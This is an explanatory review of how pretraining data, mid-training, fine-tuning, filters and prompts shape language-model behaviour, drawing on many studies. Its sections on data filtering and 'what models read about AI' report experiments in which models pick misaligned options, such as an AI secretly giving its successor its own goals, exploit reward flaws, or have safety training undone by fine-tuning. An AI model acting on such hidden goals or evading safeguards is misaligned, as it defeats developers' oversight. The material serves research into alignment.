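# How design decisions shape the behaviour of generative AI models

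## What are the design decisions, and what would it mean to explain their effects?

A generative AI model is a computer program that learns from a very large collection of examples to produce text, images or other media. The best-known kind is the language model, which produces text and is the core of products such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers shape a language model's answers indirectly, by choosing the documents it learns from, the sample answers it imitates, the answers that earn a reward, the standing instructions it receives and the checks placed around it. These choices often have effects that the developers did not intend. For example, models have learned to flatter their users, refuse harmless requests and overuse stock phrases. Explaining such a behaviour means finding which choice produced it and how.

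### A model as a distribution over responses

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. For example, after "The capital of Australia is", a model might give "Canberra" a probability of 0.80, "Sydney" 0.15 and all other tokens together 0.05 (the figures are invented). Software around the model picks one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. If the model then gives a full stop a probability of 0.60, the response "Canberra." has a probability of 0.80 × 0.60 = 0.48.

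Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Post-Training*, write the general rule as a product of this kind:

$$p(y \mid x;\ \text{weights}) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x,\ y_1, \dots, y_{t-1};\ \text{weights})$$

Here x is the context, meaning all the text the model is given; y is the response, a sequence of T tokens; and the weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts. Each factor depends on the tokens before it, so a small change early in a response can change the rest of it. Once the model has written "Sydney", for example, it is continuing a text in which Sydney is the capital.

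On this view, a behaviour is a pattern of probabilities. A model is sycophantic if, over some range of contexts, it assigns flattering responses more probability than it should. A design decision explains the sycophancy to the extent that it raised the probability of those responses.

A single answer is weak evidence about the pattern. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, distinguishes the distribution a model has learned from the samples a product draws from it. Many products have a temperature setting, which sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the software picks a token. In the Australian example, a low temperature would yield "Canberra" nearly every time, while a high one would produce "Sydney" fairly often. Lin attributes the familiar voice of AI assistants partly to such default settings, which an operator can change without altering the model's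 weights.

### From pretraining to deployment

Most companies disclose little about how they produced their models' weights. By contrast, a team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence released *K2-Horizon* (2026), a family of six models, together with the training data, the code and checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) from every stage. The largest model has about 375 billion weights, and its development is a reasonable example of the usual stages.

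Pretraining comes first and takes most of the computing. The model predicts the next token in web pages, code, mathematics, scientific papers and multilingual text, and an optimisation procedure adjusts the weights to make the token that actually came next more probable. The flagship was pretrained on 15.1 trillion tokens. The main decision at this stage is what data to include. About 10 trillion tokens of the pretraining data are synthetic, so the data is no longer simply a record of human writing.

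Mid-training continues with the same objective on a smaller, more selective dataset. For the flagship, this meant about 1.9 trillion tokens, with more long documents, code, reasoning and instruction following, while the amount of text the model could take in at once grew from roughly 8,000 tokens to 512,000. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that mid-training has no standard definition and uses the term for any phase between pretraining and post-training. Because of mid-training, a base model, which has only learned to predict text, may already have seen a good deal of assistant-like material. The K2 developers, for example, included records of AI agents at work in their mid-training data, laid out in the developers' chat format.

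Post-training is everything after that, and it turns a text predictor into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example responses. Preference training makes the responses that raters prefer more likely. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) does this through a reward model that scores responses, while direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains directly on pairs of better and worse answers. A setting controls how strongly preference training changes the model. In reinforcement learning more generally, the model attempts a task, a verifier scores the outcome, and the update makes successful attempts more likely.

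The order of these steps varies. For the *K2-Horizon* flagship, the developers trained five copies by reinforcement learning, one each for search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning, and instruction following combined with knowing when to abstain. They then merged the weights and finished with SFT on 330 billion tokens. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a more conventional sequence of SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. So "the effect of SFT" can mean its effect on a raw base model or on one that has already been through a lot of reinforcement learning, and there is no reason to expect the two effects to match.

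At deployment the developer places the finished model inside a product. In ordinary use the weights no longer change.

### Three places where a decision can act

Each of these decisions affects the output through the weights, the context or the surrounding software, and the formula above helps to distinguish these three routes. Data, fine-tuning examples and rewards change the weights, and therefore the model's probabilities for every later user. A system prompt, text that the developer or operator places before the user's message, changes only the context x. The surrounding software changes the model's input or output but not its probabilities.

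In the Australian example, fine-tuning on thousands of sentences that name Sydney as the capital would lower the 0.80 probability of "Canberra" in every later conversation. A system prompt instruction to answer in French would also shift the probabilities, but only until the instruction was deleted. A deployment filter that blocks any response containing "Sydney" would leave the model's probabilities at 0.80 for "Canberra" and 0.15 for "Sydney", and about 15% of users would see a notice instead of an answer.

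The effects of filters and post-training can look identical from the outside. Lin gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. In the company's own app, filters on the server monitor prompts and responses and interrupt or overwrite answers about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen protests. Running a downloaded copy avoids those filters, but the censorship that post-training built into the weights remains. Outside groups have reduced this remaining censorship by fine-tuning the model on factual answers to the suppressed questions, or by editing the weights most closely associated with the refusals. Outsiders can reach a closed model only through the company's servers, so they have no good way to tell how much of a refusal comes from filters and how much from post-training.

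Lin draws a further point from the case, against the common picture of safety training as a detachable layer over a neutral core. Post-training adjusts the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills, so there is nothing to peel off. (Nor was the core neutral, since the pretraining data had slants and omissions of its own.)

### Looking inside the network

The network computes the probabilities from the context through a stack of layers, 61 of them in the *K2-Horizon* flagship. At each layer it holds a list of numbers, called activations, for every token position. In the flagship, each list has 6,144 numbers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe the stack as a shared channel, where each layer reads the current list, computes something and adds the result back. Within a layer, attention mostly moves information between positions, while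 the multi-layer perceptron transforms the information at each position separately.

A list of 6,144 numbers is a point in a space of 6,144 dimensions, and many tools for studying models rely on the idea that some properties correspond to directions in that space. If the unit vector φ represents French text, for example, then the projection φ·h measures how strongly the activations h express that property. Barez and colleagues regard this idea as a useful approximation that holds for some properties but not others.

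A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property off the activations. It might learn from labelled examples to tell true statements from false ones. Steering changes the activations h while the model runs, to see whether the behaviour changes too. Researchers either add a multiple of a direction φ (h + aφ) or subtract the component along it (h − (φ·h)φ). Activation patching copies activations from one run into another. Suppose the model answers "Paris" to one prompt and "Rome" to a second. If copying one layer's activations from the first run into the second changes "Rome" to "Paris", those activations carry information that the answer depends on.

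A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is useful when nobody knows in advance which property to look for. It learns a large dictionary of directions, usually several times as many as the activation space has dimensions, and reconstructs each activation from a handful of them. Many of these directions, called features, appear to have a plain meaning, such as a topic or a tone. However, there may be other good dictionaries, and naming a feature after the texts that activate it most does not show what the feature does.

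Probes are the easiest of these tools to over-interpret. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) trained a small vision model to count black shapes in an image. The model has activations for each patch of the image and for one summary position that combines information from the whole image. In the last layers, a probe could recover the total count from a single object's patch with over 90% accuracy, but replacing that patch's activations with those from an image with a different count didn't change the model's answer. In the middle layers, probes did poorly, but replacing one object's activations could change the answer from one to two. Huang and Chang tentatively suggest that the summary position already holds the count by the last layers, so the model doesn't use the accurate information in the patches.

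Language models show a similar gap. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) instructed Google's Gemma-2-9B to answer falsely, and used an SAE to split the direction of a truth probe on the model into features. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model's answer flipped up to 27% of the model's true-or-false answers. Removing the same number of features that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%. The 27% is close to a best case. Over five repeat runs with a smaller set of features, the averages were 10.5%, 5.9% and 1.0%, though the order was the same each time.

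### Four grades of evidence

Claims about the effect of a design decision rest on evidence of four grades:

1. An observed association: models that differ in the decision also differ in the behaviour.
2. A controlled experiment: researchers change the decision and nothing else, and the behaviour changes.
3. A confirmed intermediary: the decision changes something inside the model, and intervening on that thing changes the behaviour.
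4. A predictive formula: a formula or model forecasts the size of the effect in cases that played no part in building it.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, rank claims about model internals in a similar way, using a ladder from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Claims about associations are on the bottom rung, claims about interventions are on the middle one, and claims about what would have happened in one particular case are at the top. They argue that evidence from one rung does not support a claim on the next. Their ladder has one rung for interventions, but explaining the effects of design decisions requires two, because retraining a model on different data tests something different from editing its activations.

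An association is easy to find but hard to interpret. *Not X, but When* (2026) reports on a "not X, but Y" writing tic in Mandarin. Models available only through a company's interface produced it 2.38 to 8.68 times per 10,000 characters, compared with 0.94 in human writing. Twelve smaller open checkpoints, given the same prompts, ranged from 0 to 1.41. Something about the commercial models evidently encourages the tic, but they differ from the open ones in too many ways for this comparison to identify the cause.

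Comparisons of released models generally have this problem. If two models differ in data, training objective and amount of training, and one flatters more, any of the three could be the cause. Comparing more models helps only if developers vary their decisions independently, but they tend to follow the same trends, and they often don't release weak models. In *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) catalogued 92 open base models. They predicted benchmark scores with 3 to 28% less error when they used details of data and architecture as well as model size and amount of training. Models whose output looked more like web text tended to score worse on truthfulness. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that these findings are observational, so they also trained some small models on different data mixtures. The results mostly agreed, although on one measure of truthfulness a mix with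 50% web text did slightly better than one with 30%.

Broad labels such as "open" and "proprietary" can explain little about how a model behaves. *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) tested how models handle different kinds of conditional sentence and found no sign that open and proprietary models differed in accuracy. Individual models did differ, which the study attributes to largely opaque combinations of data, internal representations and fine-tuning.

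A controlled experiment removes the ambiguity by design. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) trained 18 small models, using six random seeds for each of three architectures, with the same text at the same steps for every architecture. Training involves chance, so if two models that differ only in seed behave as differently as two that differ in the design decision, the experiment has not shown that the decision has an effect.

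Such experiments are rare at full scale because each arm requires its own training run. Four of the *K2-Horizon* models come close, since they share the same 22-trillion-token corpus and the same recipe. That rules out the data as the source of any difference between them, but one of the four also differs from the others in several architectural features at once. Comparing checkpoints from before and after a training stage takes less compute, but it shows the effect of the whole stage rather than of a single decision, because each stage combines its own data, objective and length. Most clean experiments use small models or change only a late step that takes little compute, and their results may not carry over to larger models.

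Even a perfect experiment of this sort shows that the decision matters without showing how it changes the model internally. Suppose fine-tuning on short answers makes a model curt, and researchers suspect a "brevity" direction in its activations. They would need to show that fine-tuning moved the activations along that direction, that adding it to the original model makes that model curt, and that removing it from the fine-tuned model brings back the longer answers. If only half the lost length returns, half of the effect is still unexplained. A null result is also ambiguous, because networks often have redundant pathways that take over when one is blocked, as Barez and colleagues point out. Success on the tested prompts shows that this is one route to the behaviour, but there may be others. Finding the internal route also does not identify the training data behind it, and the methods for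 tracing behaviour back to data have limits too.

The clearest examples of a predictive formula are scaling laws. Liu and colleagues give the classic form:

$$L(N, D) = \left[\left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{\alpha_N/\alpha_D} + \frac{D_c}{D}\right]^{\alpha_D}$$

L is the model's average error in predicting the next token, N is the number of weights, and D is the number of training tokens. Researchers fit the four constants to a series of training runs. When data are plentiful, the second term vanishes and L becomes (N_c/N)^α_N, so doubling the number of weights multiplies the error by 2^−α_N. Developers can fit the curve on small models and use it to forecast a large model's error before paying to train it.

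The formula does not cover flattery or refusals, and even benchmark scores follow it unevenly. On TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, Liu and colleagues found what looks like a U-shaped relation with scale. Their own regression does forecast the scores of models it was not fitted to, but forecasting another released model is easier than forecasting the effect of changing only the data. The *K2-Horizon* developers needed the harder kind of forecast to choose their data mix. They relied on the benchmark scores they predicted for full-sized models instead of the scores they measured in small trials, and this led them to a web-heavy mix. Their choice need not conflict with the link Liu and colleagues found between web text and lower truthfulness, since the best mix depends on which scores a developer sets out to predict.

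## How does the choice of pretraining data shape later behaviour?

Pretraining data affects both what a model knows and how it tends to act. A model trained on no organic chemistry will fail a chemistry exam, while one trained on a lot of abusive text may be more likely to write abuse without knowing more than other models. Developers have tried to control both knowledge and tendencies through data filtering, which means removing or down-weighting examples before training. Filtering has worked well for limiting what models know, but its effect on tendencies has been mixed, and adding suitable documents has often changed them more than removing unsuitable ones.

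### Removing a subject from the data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to train language models that know little about biological threats. Their stand-in for this knowledge was WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of biology that is related to such threats but not itself dangerous.

The filter has two stages. The first is a blocklist of technical terms, which a language model drew up from about 24,000 documents on threat-related biology. Roughly 92% of pretraining documents contain too few of these terms to be flagged, and they go straight into the training data. In the second stage, a small classifier reads the rest and discards those that look like threat-related biology, so an ordinary article that mentions pathogens can stay. The classifier used less than 1% as much compute as the training.

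O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. They used the same architecture for every model and topped up the filtered datasets to the full length, so the comparison isolates the choice of data. The strictest filter skipped the classifier and removed every document that the blocklist caught, about 8% of the pretraining set.

Ignorance was hard to measure with the original test, because always choosing the longest of the four answers scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also built a second version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models scored at about chance on that version, and filtering caused no apparent loss of general knowledge or common sense.

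Anyone who downloads a model's weights can train it further, and safeguards added in post-training usually fail within a few hundred steps. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of text about the removed subject, more than ten times as much as the post-training safeguards they were compared with. Fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopedia text also quickly undid those safeguards, but it did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of the removed subject.

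The natural explanation is that post-training only suppresses knowledge that remains in the weights, whereas a filtered model has to learn the subject from scratch. However, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* that filtered models may relearn slowly partly because of how the weights represent what the model computes, not just because information is missing. If so, the cause of their resistance to relearning would be partly uncertain, but their low scores before further training would not be in question.

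A model trained on filtered data can still use information supplied in its prompt. Filtered models did well when the prompt included an abstract containing the answer. Circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles the activations for a chosen subject, blocked this, so the two approaches complement each other. However, no combination of filtering and circuit breaking withstood further training and supplied text when both were used together.

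O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 300 million tokens is not much, and that someone who can run a hundred steps of fine-tuning can probably run thousands. They expect good data to be the scarcer resource, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make. Their models performed well below the best models of their size, had no instruction tuning, and were tested only on multiple-choice questions.

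Some developers of biological models already filter their training data this way. For example, the training data of Evo 2, a model of DNA, leaves out viruses that infect animals, plants and other eukaryotes. But as *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) points out, nobody knows how Evo 2 would have performed without the exclusion.

### Filtering tokens, and training against the removed text

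Filtering whole documents is imprecise because an article about farming may contain two sentences about a disease, and models can learn from such fragments. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some basic French from phrases scattered through English pages. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore filtered individual tokens. They trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion weights, treating medicine as the subject to remove and biology as a related subject to keep. In the most effective version, a classifier flags the medical tokens, a placeholder replaces them, and the model never learns to predict them.

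Rathi and Radford express the effect of filtering as a compute slowdown, which is the compute used to train a filtered model divided by the compute an unfiltered model needs to reach the same error on medical text. At 1.8 billion weights, the slowdown was about 30 for document filtering and over 7,000 for token removal. Token removal made the model slightly worse in biology and no worse in more distant subjects. Both slowdowns grew with model size, which is encouraging, although 1.8 billion weights is tiny by current standards.

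*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) filters out the most medical documents, a fifth of the corpus, and also trains the model against some of them. After every 50 ordinary training steps, it takes one step in the opposite direction on removed documents, which makes the model worse at predicting them. At about 1 billion weights, the resulting model needed 2.09 million tokens of medical text to match an unfiltered model's error on such text, compared with 0.10 million for document filtering alone and 0.23 million for token filtering. Predictions on general text hardly got worse. In the smallest model, with 113 million weights, the advantage over document filtering was only threefold, so this method also seems to work better in larger models.

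These budgets are tiny compared with the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, and further training eventually undid every method that Glarou and Jaggi tried. But Glarou and Jaggi count tokens only until the model predicts medical text as well as an unfiltered model does, while O'Brien and colleagues test a much larger model on specialised facts. Learning the vocabulary and style of medical papers presumably takes less text than learning their content.

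### Why toxicity is harder to filter out

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, trained models of about a billion weights on a fixed amount of cleaned web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, a forum notorious for abuse. The base model trained only on clean text still scored 41 out of 100 for toxicity when it continued prompts from a standard test. The score rose to about 50 when 10% of the training data came from 4chan.

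The 10% model became less toxic than the clean model once Li and colleagues tried to reduce the toxicity of both. DPO lowered the clean model's toxicity only to 39, but the 10% model's to 27. Steering reduced toxicity further. Weak steering brought the 10% model down to 16, whereas strong steering brought the clean model down to 20 and did more damage to its general text prediction. After SFT, the two models scored almost the same (39 and 38). Raising the share of 4chan text beyond about 10 to 15% gave no further benefit.

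Their explanation concerns the geometry of the activations. A network has more properties to represent than it has dimensions, so some of the directions have to overlap. For a property with unit direction v_i, Li and colleagues define entanglement as the largest overlap with any other property's direction:

$$E_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|$$

If toxicity had an overlap of 0.8 with informal speech, then steering one unit away from toxicity would also make the text 0.8 units less informal. In a toy network, a rare property became less entangled as Li and colleagues added data about it. In language models, they found that probes detected toxicity slightly more accurately after training on 4chan text, and that steering removed more toxicity for a similar loss of general ability. Both findings fit the explanation but don't confirm it, because Li and colleagues did not measure the overlap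 itself in the language models.

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, found a similar pattern for harmful requests. They pretrained models with 1.7 billion weights on different data, gave them all safety training, and then fine-tuned them on school mathematics, which tends to weaken safety training. Harmful requests then succeeded 38.8% of the time against the model pretrained on raw web data. Pretraining only on the documents with the best safety score raised the rate to 43.8%. Adding rewritten versions of unsafe documents, with context and an explanation of the risks, cut it to 33.6%. Adding sample refusals lowered it to 25.1%, and adding educational texts on why such behaviour is harmful lowered it to 20.0%. Finally, they tagged unsafe passages during pretraining so that software could later steer the model away from text likely to attract the tag, which reduced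 the rate to about 8%.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest how these results might fit with their own. Scientific knowledge is precise and comes from a small share of the documents, so a model that never sees those documents has little to reconstruct it from. A model doesn't need such knowledge to produce toxic text or comply with harmful requests. Insults consist mostly of ordinary words, which would explain why the model trained on clean text was still fairly toxic. Filtering also removes the examples from which a model learns to recognise abuse, and post-training may depend on that ability.

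Rathi and Radford tested recognition by training their models to refuse medical questions and answer other ones. The model trained with token removal refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable rise in other refusals. The document-filtered model, however, refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. They suggest that the token-removal model only had to tell unfamiliar tokens from familiar ones. In line with this, probes on the filtered models could separate medical text from other text but struggled to separate neurology from infectious disease. That cue is not available for toxicity, because the same words also appear in harmless contexts in the model's training data.

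The distinction between knowledge and tendencies is still a hypothesis, since the experiments behind it differ in model size, data and tests. A result from O'Brien and colleagues also supports it. When they fine-tuned the models from *Safety Pretraining* to undo their safety training, those pretrained on filtered data were not consistently more resistant than those pretrained on unfiltered data.

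### What models read about AI

Web text also contains a great deal about AI, from science fiction to research on deceptive machines. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether training a model on text about badly behaved AI systems makes it act like them. They used Claude to write 4,174 questions, each presenting an AI with a dilemma and two options, one aligned and one misaligned. In one question, the AI is designing its successor and can give it either the developers' goals or, secretly, its own.

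For 2,671 of the questions, other language models wrote documents in which an AI faces a similar situation and chooses well or badly, with nearly 3,000 of each kind per question. The remaining 1,503 questions had no matching documents, to test whether any effect would carry over. Tice and colleagues compared four main models of 6.9 billion weights. One used unfiltered data, and a second used data from which a blocklist had removed most discussion of AI, about 9% of the documents. The other two used unfiltered data plus about 1% of added examples, misaligned for one model and aligned for the other. All four later went through the same SFT and DPO. In further models, the examples appeared only in mid-training, or only in an extra billion tokens at the end.

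The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned option, in per cent. The last two columns give the results on matched questions after post-training, first without a system prompt and then with one that describes the model as helpful, honest and harmless.

| Pretraining data | Base model, matched questions | Base model, held-out questions | Post-trained, no system prompt | Post-trained, with system prompt |
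|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45 | 40 | 35 | 34 |
| AI discourse filtered out | 31 | 22 | 31 | 28 |
| Misaligned examples throughout | 51 | 40 | 27 | 21 |
| Misaligned examples in mid-training only | 67 | 60 | 45 | 42 |
| Misaligned examples at the end only | 74 | 68 | 46 | 43 |
| Aligned examples throughout | 9 | 6 | 13 | 9 |
| Aligned examples in mid-training only | 6 | 4 | 24 | 14 |
| Aligned examples at the end only | 1 | 1 | 15 | 9 |

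Filtering helped here, but adding aligned examples helped far more. Filtering can therefore affect a tendency. The benefit of the aligned examples carried over to the held-out questions, but the small harm from including misaligned examples throughout pretraining did not. Post-training narrowed the differences between the models but did not remove them. With the system prompt, the unfiltered model still chose the misaligned option 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on aligned examples. Changing the data also lowered average scores on general benchmarks by 2 to 4 percentage points.

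Adding aligned examples only at the end gave most of this benefit, using about 500 million synthetic tokens instead of 5.5 billion. After post-training, the result was nearly as good (15% against 13%, or 9% for both with the system prompt). A developer could therefore try the method on an existing base model without repeating the pretraining. Adding the examples only during mid-training did less well, at 24%, and Tice and colleagues have no clear explanation for why the timing made a difference.

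Surprisingly, the model that read misaligned examples throughout training chose the misaligned option less often after post-training than the unfiltered model did, 27% against 35%. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure made the bad behaviour easier for post-training to target, as with toxicity in the experiments of Li and colleagues. A model that saw the same examples only late in training chose the misaligned option more often, about 45% of the time. Perhaps exposure has to come early enough to shape how the model represents the behaviour. However, the misalignment rate of the model that read the examples throughout had already dropped early in mid-training, while it was still reading them and before any post-training. Each condition was also a single training run, so the differences may be partly due to chance.

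The two-option format makes the figures harder to interpret. A model that answers at random scores 50%, and so does one that always picks the first option, because Tice and colleagues ran every question in both orders. The unfiltered model had the strongest bias towards one position. Its 45% may therefore come more from ignoring the content of the options than from any tendency towards bad behaviour, and the rise to 51% only brought it to chance level. The low scores after aligned examples and the 67 to 74% after late misaligned ones are better evidence that the documents changed the model's choices. Even so, picking a letter is very different from acting over many steps with real tools, which these models were too weak to do.

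The effect may also be narrow. The synthetic documents closely resembled the test, and even the held-out questions had the same format and author. When Tice and colleagues used classic fiction rewritten to include kindly AI companions, the results were much weaker. The aligned examples also barely changed the models' scores on a test of general personality traits, which is evidence against a wholesale change of persona. However, *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) cites an experiment in which documents saying that language models exploit flaws in their rewards made models do so more, and documents saying the opposite made them do so less.

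How well such a tendency lasts depends on later training. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) tested models of up to 110 billion weights on an invented job, choosing ships for trading runs. In mid-training, the largest model read 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of rules. It then went through supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on examples where the charter and profit led to the same choice. When the two conflicted in later tests, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. This fell to 13% when 2% of the SFT examples (164 out of 8,192) favoured profit over the charter. The model could still recite the charter, and it endorsed the rules in conversation about as often as before.

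In that experiment, the tendency was lost but the knowledge remained. This is compatible with the lasting effects Tice and colleagues found, because their post-training safety data mostly concerned toxicity and misuse, so little of it contradicted the pretraining text about AI.

Baines and colleagues also tested two charter rules that appeared in the mid-training documents but not in the SFT examples. Mid-training raised compliance with these rules from 19% to 53% in the largest model, and from 26% to 37% in a model with 27 billion weights. The effect of mid-training also depended on the post-training method. In a third model, mid-training raised charter-following by 34 percentage points when SFT came afterwards, but by only 8 points when reinforcement learning was used instead and the model answered without reasoning first.

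## What does supervised fine-tuning change inside a model?

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) keeps the next-token objective of pretraining but trains the model on prompts paired with good responses. Developers usually count only the prediction errors on the response. According to an influential hypothesis, SFT changes little beyond format and style. Experiments that swap parts between versions of a model from before and after SFT support part of this hypothesis and contradict the rest.

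### What one training step does

For a prompt x and an example response y of T tokens, the SFT loss is

$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x,\ y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the whole response. In the Australian example, "Canberra." had a probability of 0.48, so its loss is −ln 0.48, or about 0.73. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss.

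The network gives every possible next token a raw score, called a logit, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. A training step that reduces the loss raises the logit of the example's token in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the token's current probability. It lowers every other token's logit in proportion to that token's probability. Suppose a faulty example names Sydney as Australia's capital. A step of size 1, applied directly to the logits, would raise "Sydney" from 15% to 46% and lower "Canberra" from 80% to 47%. With a correct example, the same step would only raise "Canberra" from 80% to 85%. Most of the change therefore comes from tokens to which the model gave a low probability, and examples it would have written anyway change it little.

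Real training adjusts weights instead of logits, and the same weights also produce the model's responses to other prompts. After one small step on the example (x, y), the log probability of some other response y′ to some other prompt x′ changes by approximately

$$\Delta \log p(y' \mid x') \approx \eta\ \nabla \log p(y' \mid x') \cdot \nabla \log p(y \mid x)$$

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the step size, and each ∇ term is a gradient, the list of rates at which a log probability rises with each weight. For the training example, the product is the gradient's squared length, which is positive, so the step makes that response more probable. The effect on any other response depends on whether the same weight changes make it more probable too. Training on a polite answer about tax might make the model more polite in general, more inclined to talk about tax, or both, and the loss on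 that example could be equally low in each case.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposed that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that later training, which the paper calls alignment, teaches it which format and style to use with people. If this "superficial alignment hypothesis" is right, a small set of examples should be enough to turn a base model into an assistant.

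They tested this by fine-tuning a base model with 65 billion weights on just 1,000 examples, mostly from question-and-answer forums and how-to sites, without any preference training. Human raters compared the resulting model, LIMA, with others on 300 prompts. They judged its answers at least as good as those of GPT-4, then the leading model, in 43% of cases, and those of an OpenAI model trained with RLHF in 65%. LIMA also beat a copy of the same base model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples. It could hold a conversation even though its training data contained no dialogues, and adding 30 dialogues made it much better at this.

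The result shows that a few good examples can substantially improve a model's answers, but it does not show what those examples changed. Raters who compare two answers may also be partly rewarding style. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) objects that such studies do not establish how much of alignment is superficial. Other critics point to tasks on which performance keeps improving with much more fine-tuning.

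Part of the dispute comes from the vagueness of "knowledge" and "capabilities". Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replaced them with a measurable quantity, the length of the shortest program that solves a task to a given standard when it can use the model:

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\, \text{length}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta \,\}$$

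T is the task, δ is the required score, θ is the model's weights, and P_θ is a program with access to those weights. The program can contain fine-tuning data, a few altered weights or a prompt, so different ways of adapting a model can be compared by program length. The hypothesis is then that many tasks need only a short program when a pretrained model is available, but would need a very long one without it.

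Nobody can compute the length of the shortest program, but any program that works sets an upper limit on it. Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested mathematics, translation and instruction following, and found that 151 kilobytes, about the size of one image, could be enough for strong performance on some of these tasks. Getting the best performance from a model that had only been pretrained could take megabytes or even gigabytes. Post-training shortened the necessary programs by several orders of magnitude, which is hard to explain by format alone.

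However, even a very short program could change a great deal inside the network, so finding out how far the change reaches requires examining the weights and activations.

### Small changes to almost every weight

Wang (2026), in *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training*, compared eight base models with their instruction-tuned versions. Post-training had altered all 291 weight arrays of Llama-3.1-8B, and all but two small ones of the 339 in Qwen2.5-7B. The changes were small, though. Wang measured them relative to the original weights W:

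$$\epsilon = \frac{\lVert W_{\text{after}} - W_{\text{before}} \rVert}{\lVert W_{\text{before}} \rVert}$$

Averaged over the layers, ε ranged from 0.006 in Mistral-7B to 0.156 in Llama-3.2-1B. The cosine similarity between old and new weights, which is 1 when they point in the same direction, was about 0.99 or higher throughout. Further pretraining on code or mathematics changed the weights of the Qwen2.5 models much more, lowering the similarity to between 0.53 and 0.75.

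These figures cover all of post-training, so they don't isolate SFT. According to Wang, Mistral-7B had mostly SFT and the Llama-3.2 models had heavier RLHF, but the models also differ in size, data and architecture. A small ε also doesn't mean a small change in behaviour, since a model's manner can change completely while most of its weights stay close to their original values.

### What a model represents and what it answers

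Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, tested the hypothesis more directly by comparing what models represent with what they answer. The study covered six base models with 4 to 12 billion weights and their post-trained versions. Each model had to judge whether a human or an AI had written a short chat message, newspaper excerpt or textbook chapter summary in German. Laubrock trained probes to read the correct answer from the model's activations and recorded how strongly the model preferred "AI" to "human" as its next word.

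The measure for both is d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), which comes from the psychology of perception. Pick one AI text and one human text at random, and let A be the probability that the AI text gets the stronger preference for "AI". Then

$$d' = \sqrt{2}\ \Phi^{-1}(A)$$

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. Guessing gives A = 0.5 and d′ = 0, while A = 0.76 gives d′ = 1. A negative d′ means that the model tends to rank the texts the wrong way round. A general leaning towards "human" does not affect d′, because it shifts the preference for every text alike.

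The probes did well, with a median d′ of 1.35 on the chat messages, 2.66 on the newspaper texts and 3.70 on the summaries. Simple classifiers based on word frequencies did about as well, so this information is fairly shallow. The models made little use of it in their own answers, and post-training made those answers worse on average. With the same plain prompt, d′ fell in 14 of 18 comparisons, by a mean of 0.34 (95% confidence interval 0.11 to 0.56). Across three wordings of the prompt, the mean fall was 0.29. This tendency has many exceptions, as only 8 of the 18 comparisons showed a fall with every wording.

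Post-training had the opposite effect on another task, in which the models judged whether negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" were true. The table gives the d′ of their answers, with a maximum of 4.54 for the negated statements.

| Model | Textbook summaries, base | Textbook summaries, post-trained | Negated statements, base | Negated statements, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
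| Gemma 3 4B | 0.01 | −0.49 | 0.06 | 3.46 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.64 | 0.68 | 1.97 | 4.54 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.55 | −0.02 | 4.54 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 2 7B | −0.12 | −0.44 | 0.80 | 3.10 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 0.43 | −0.04 | −0.88 | 4.54 |
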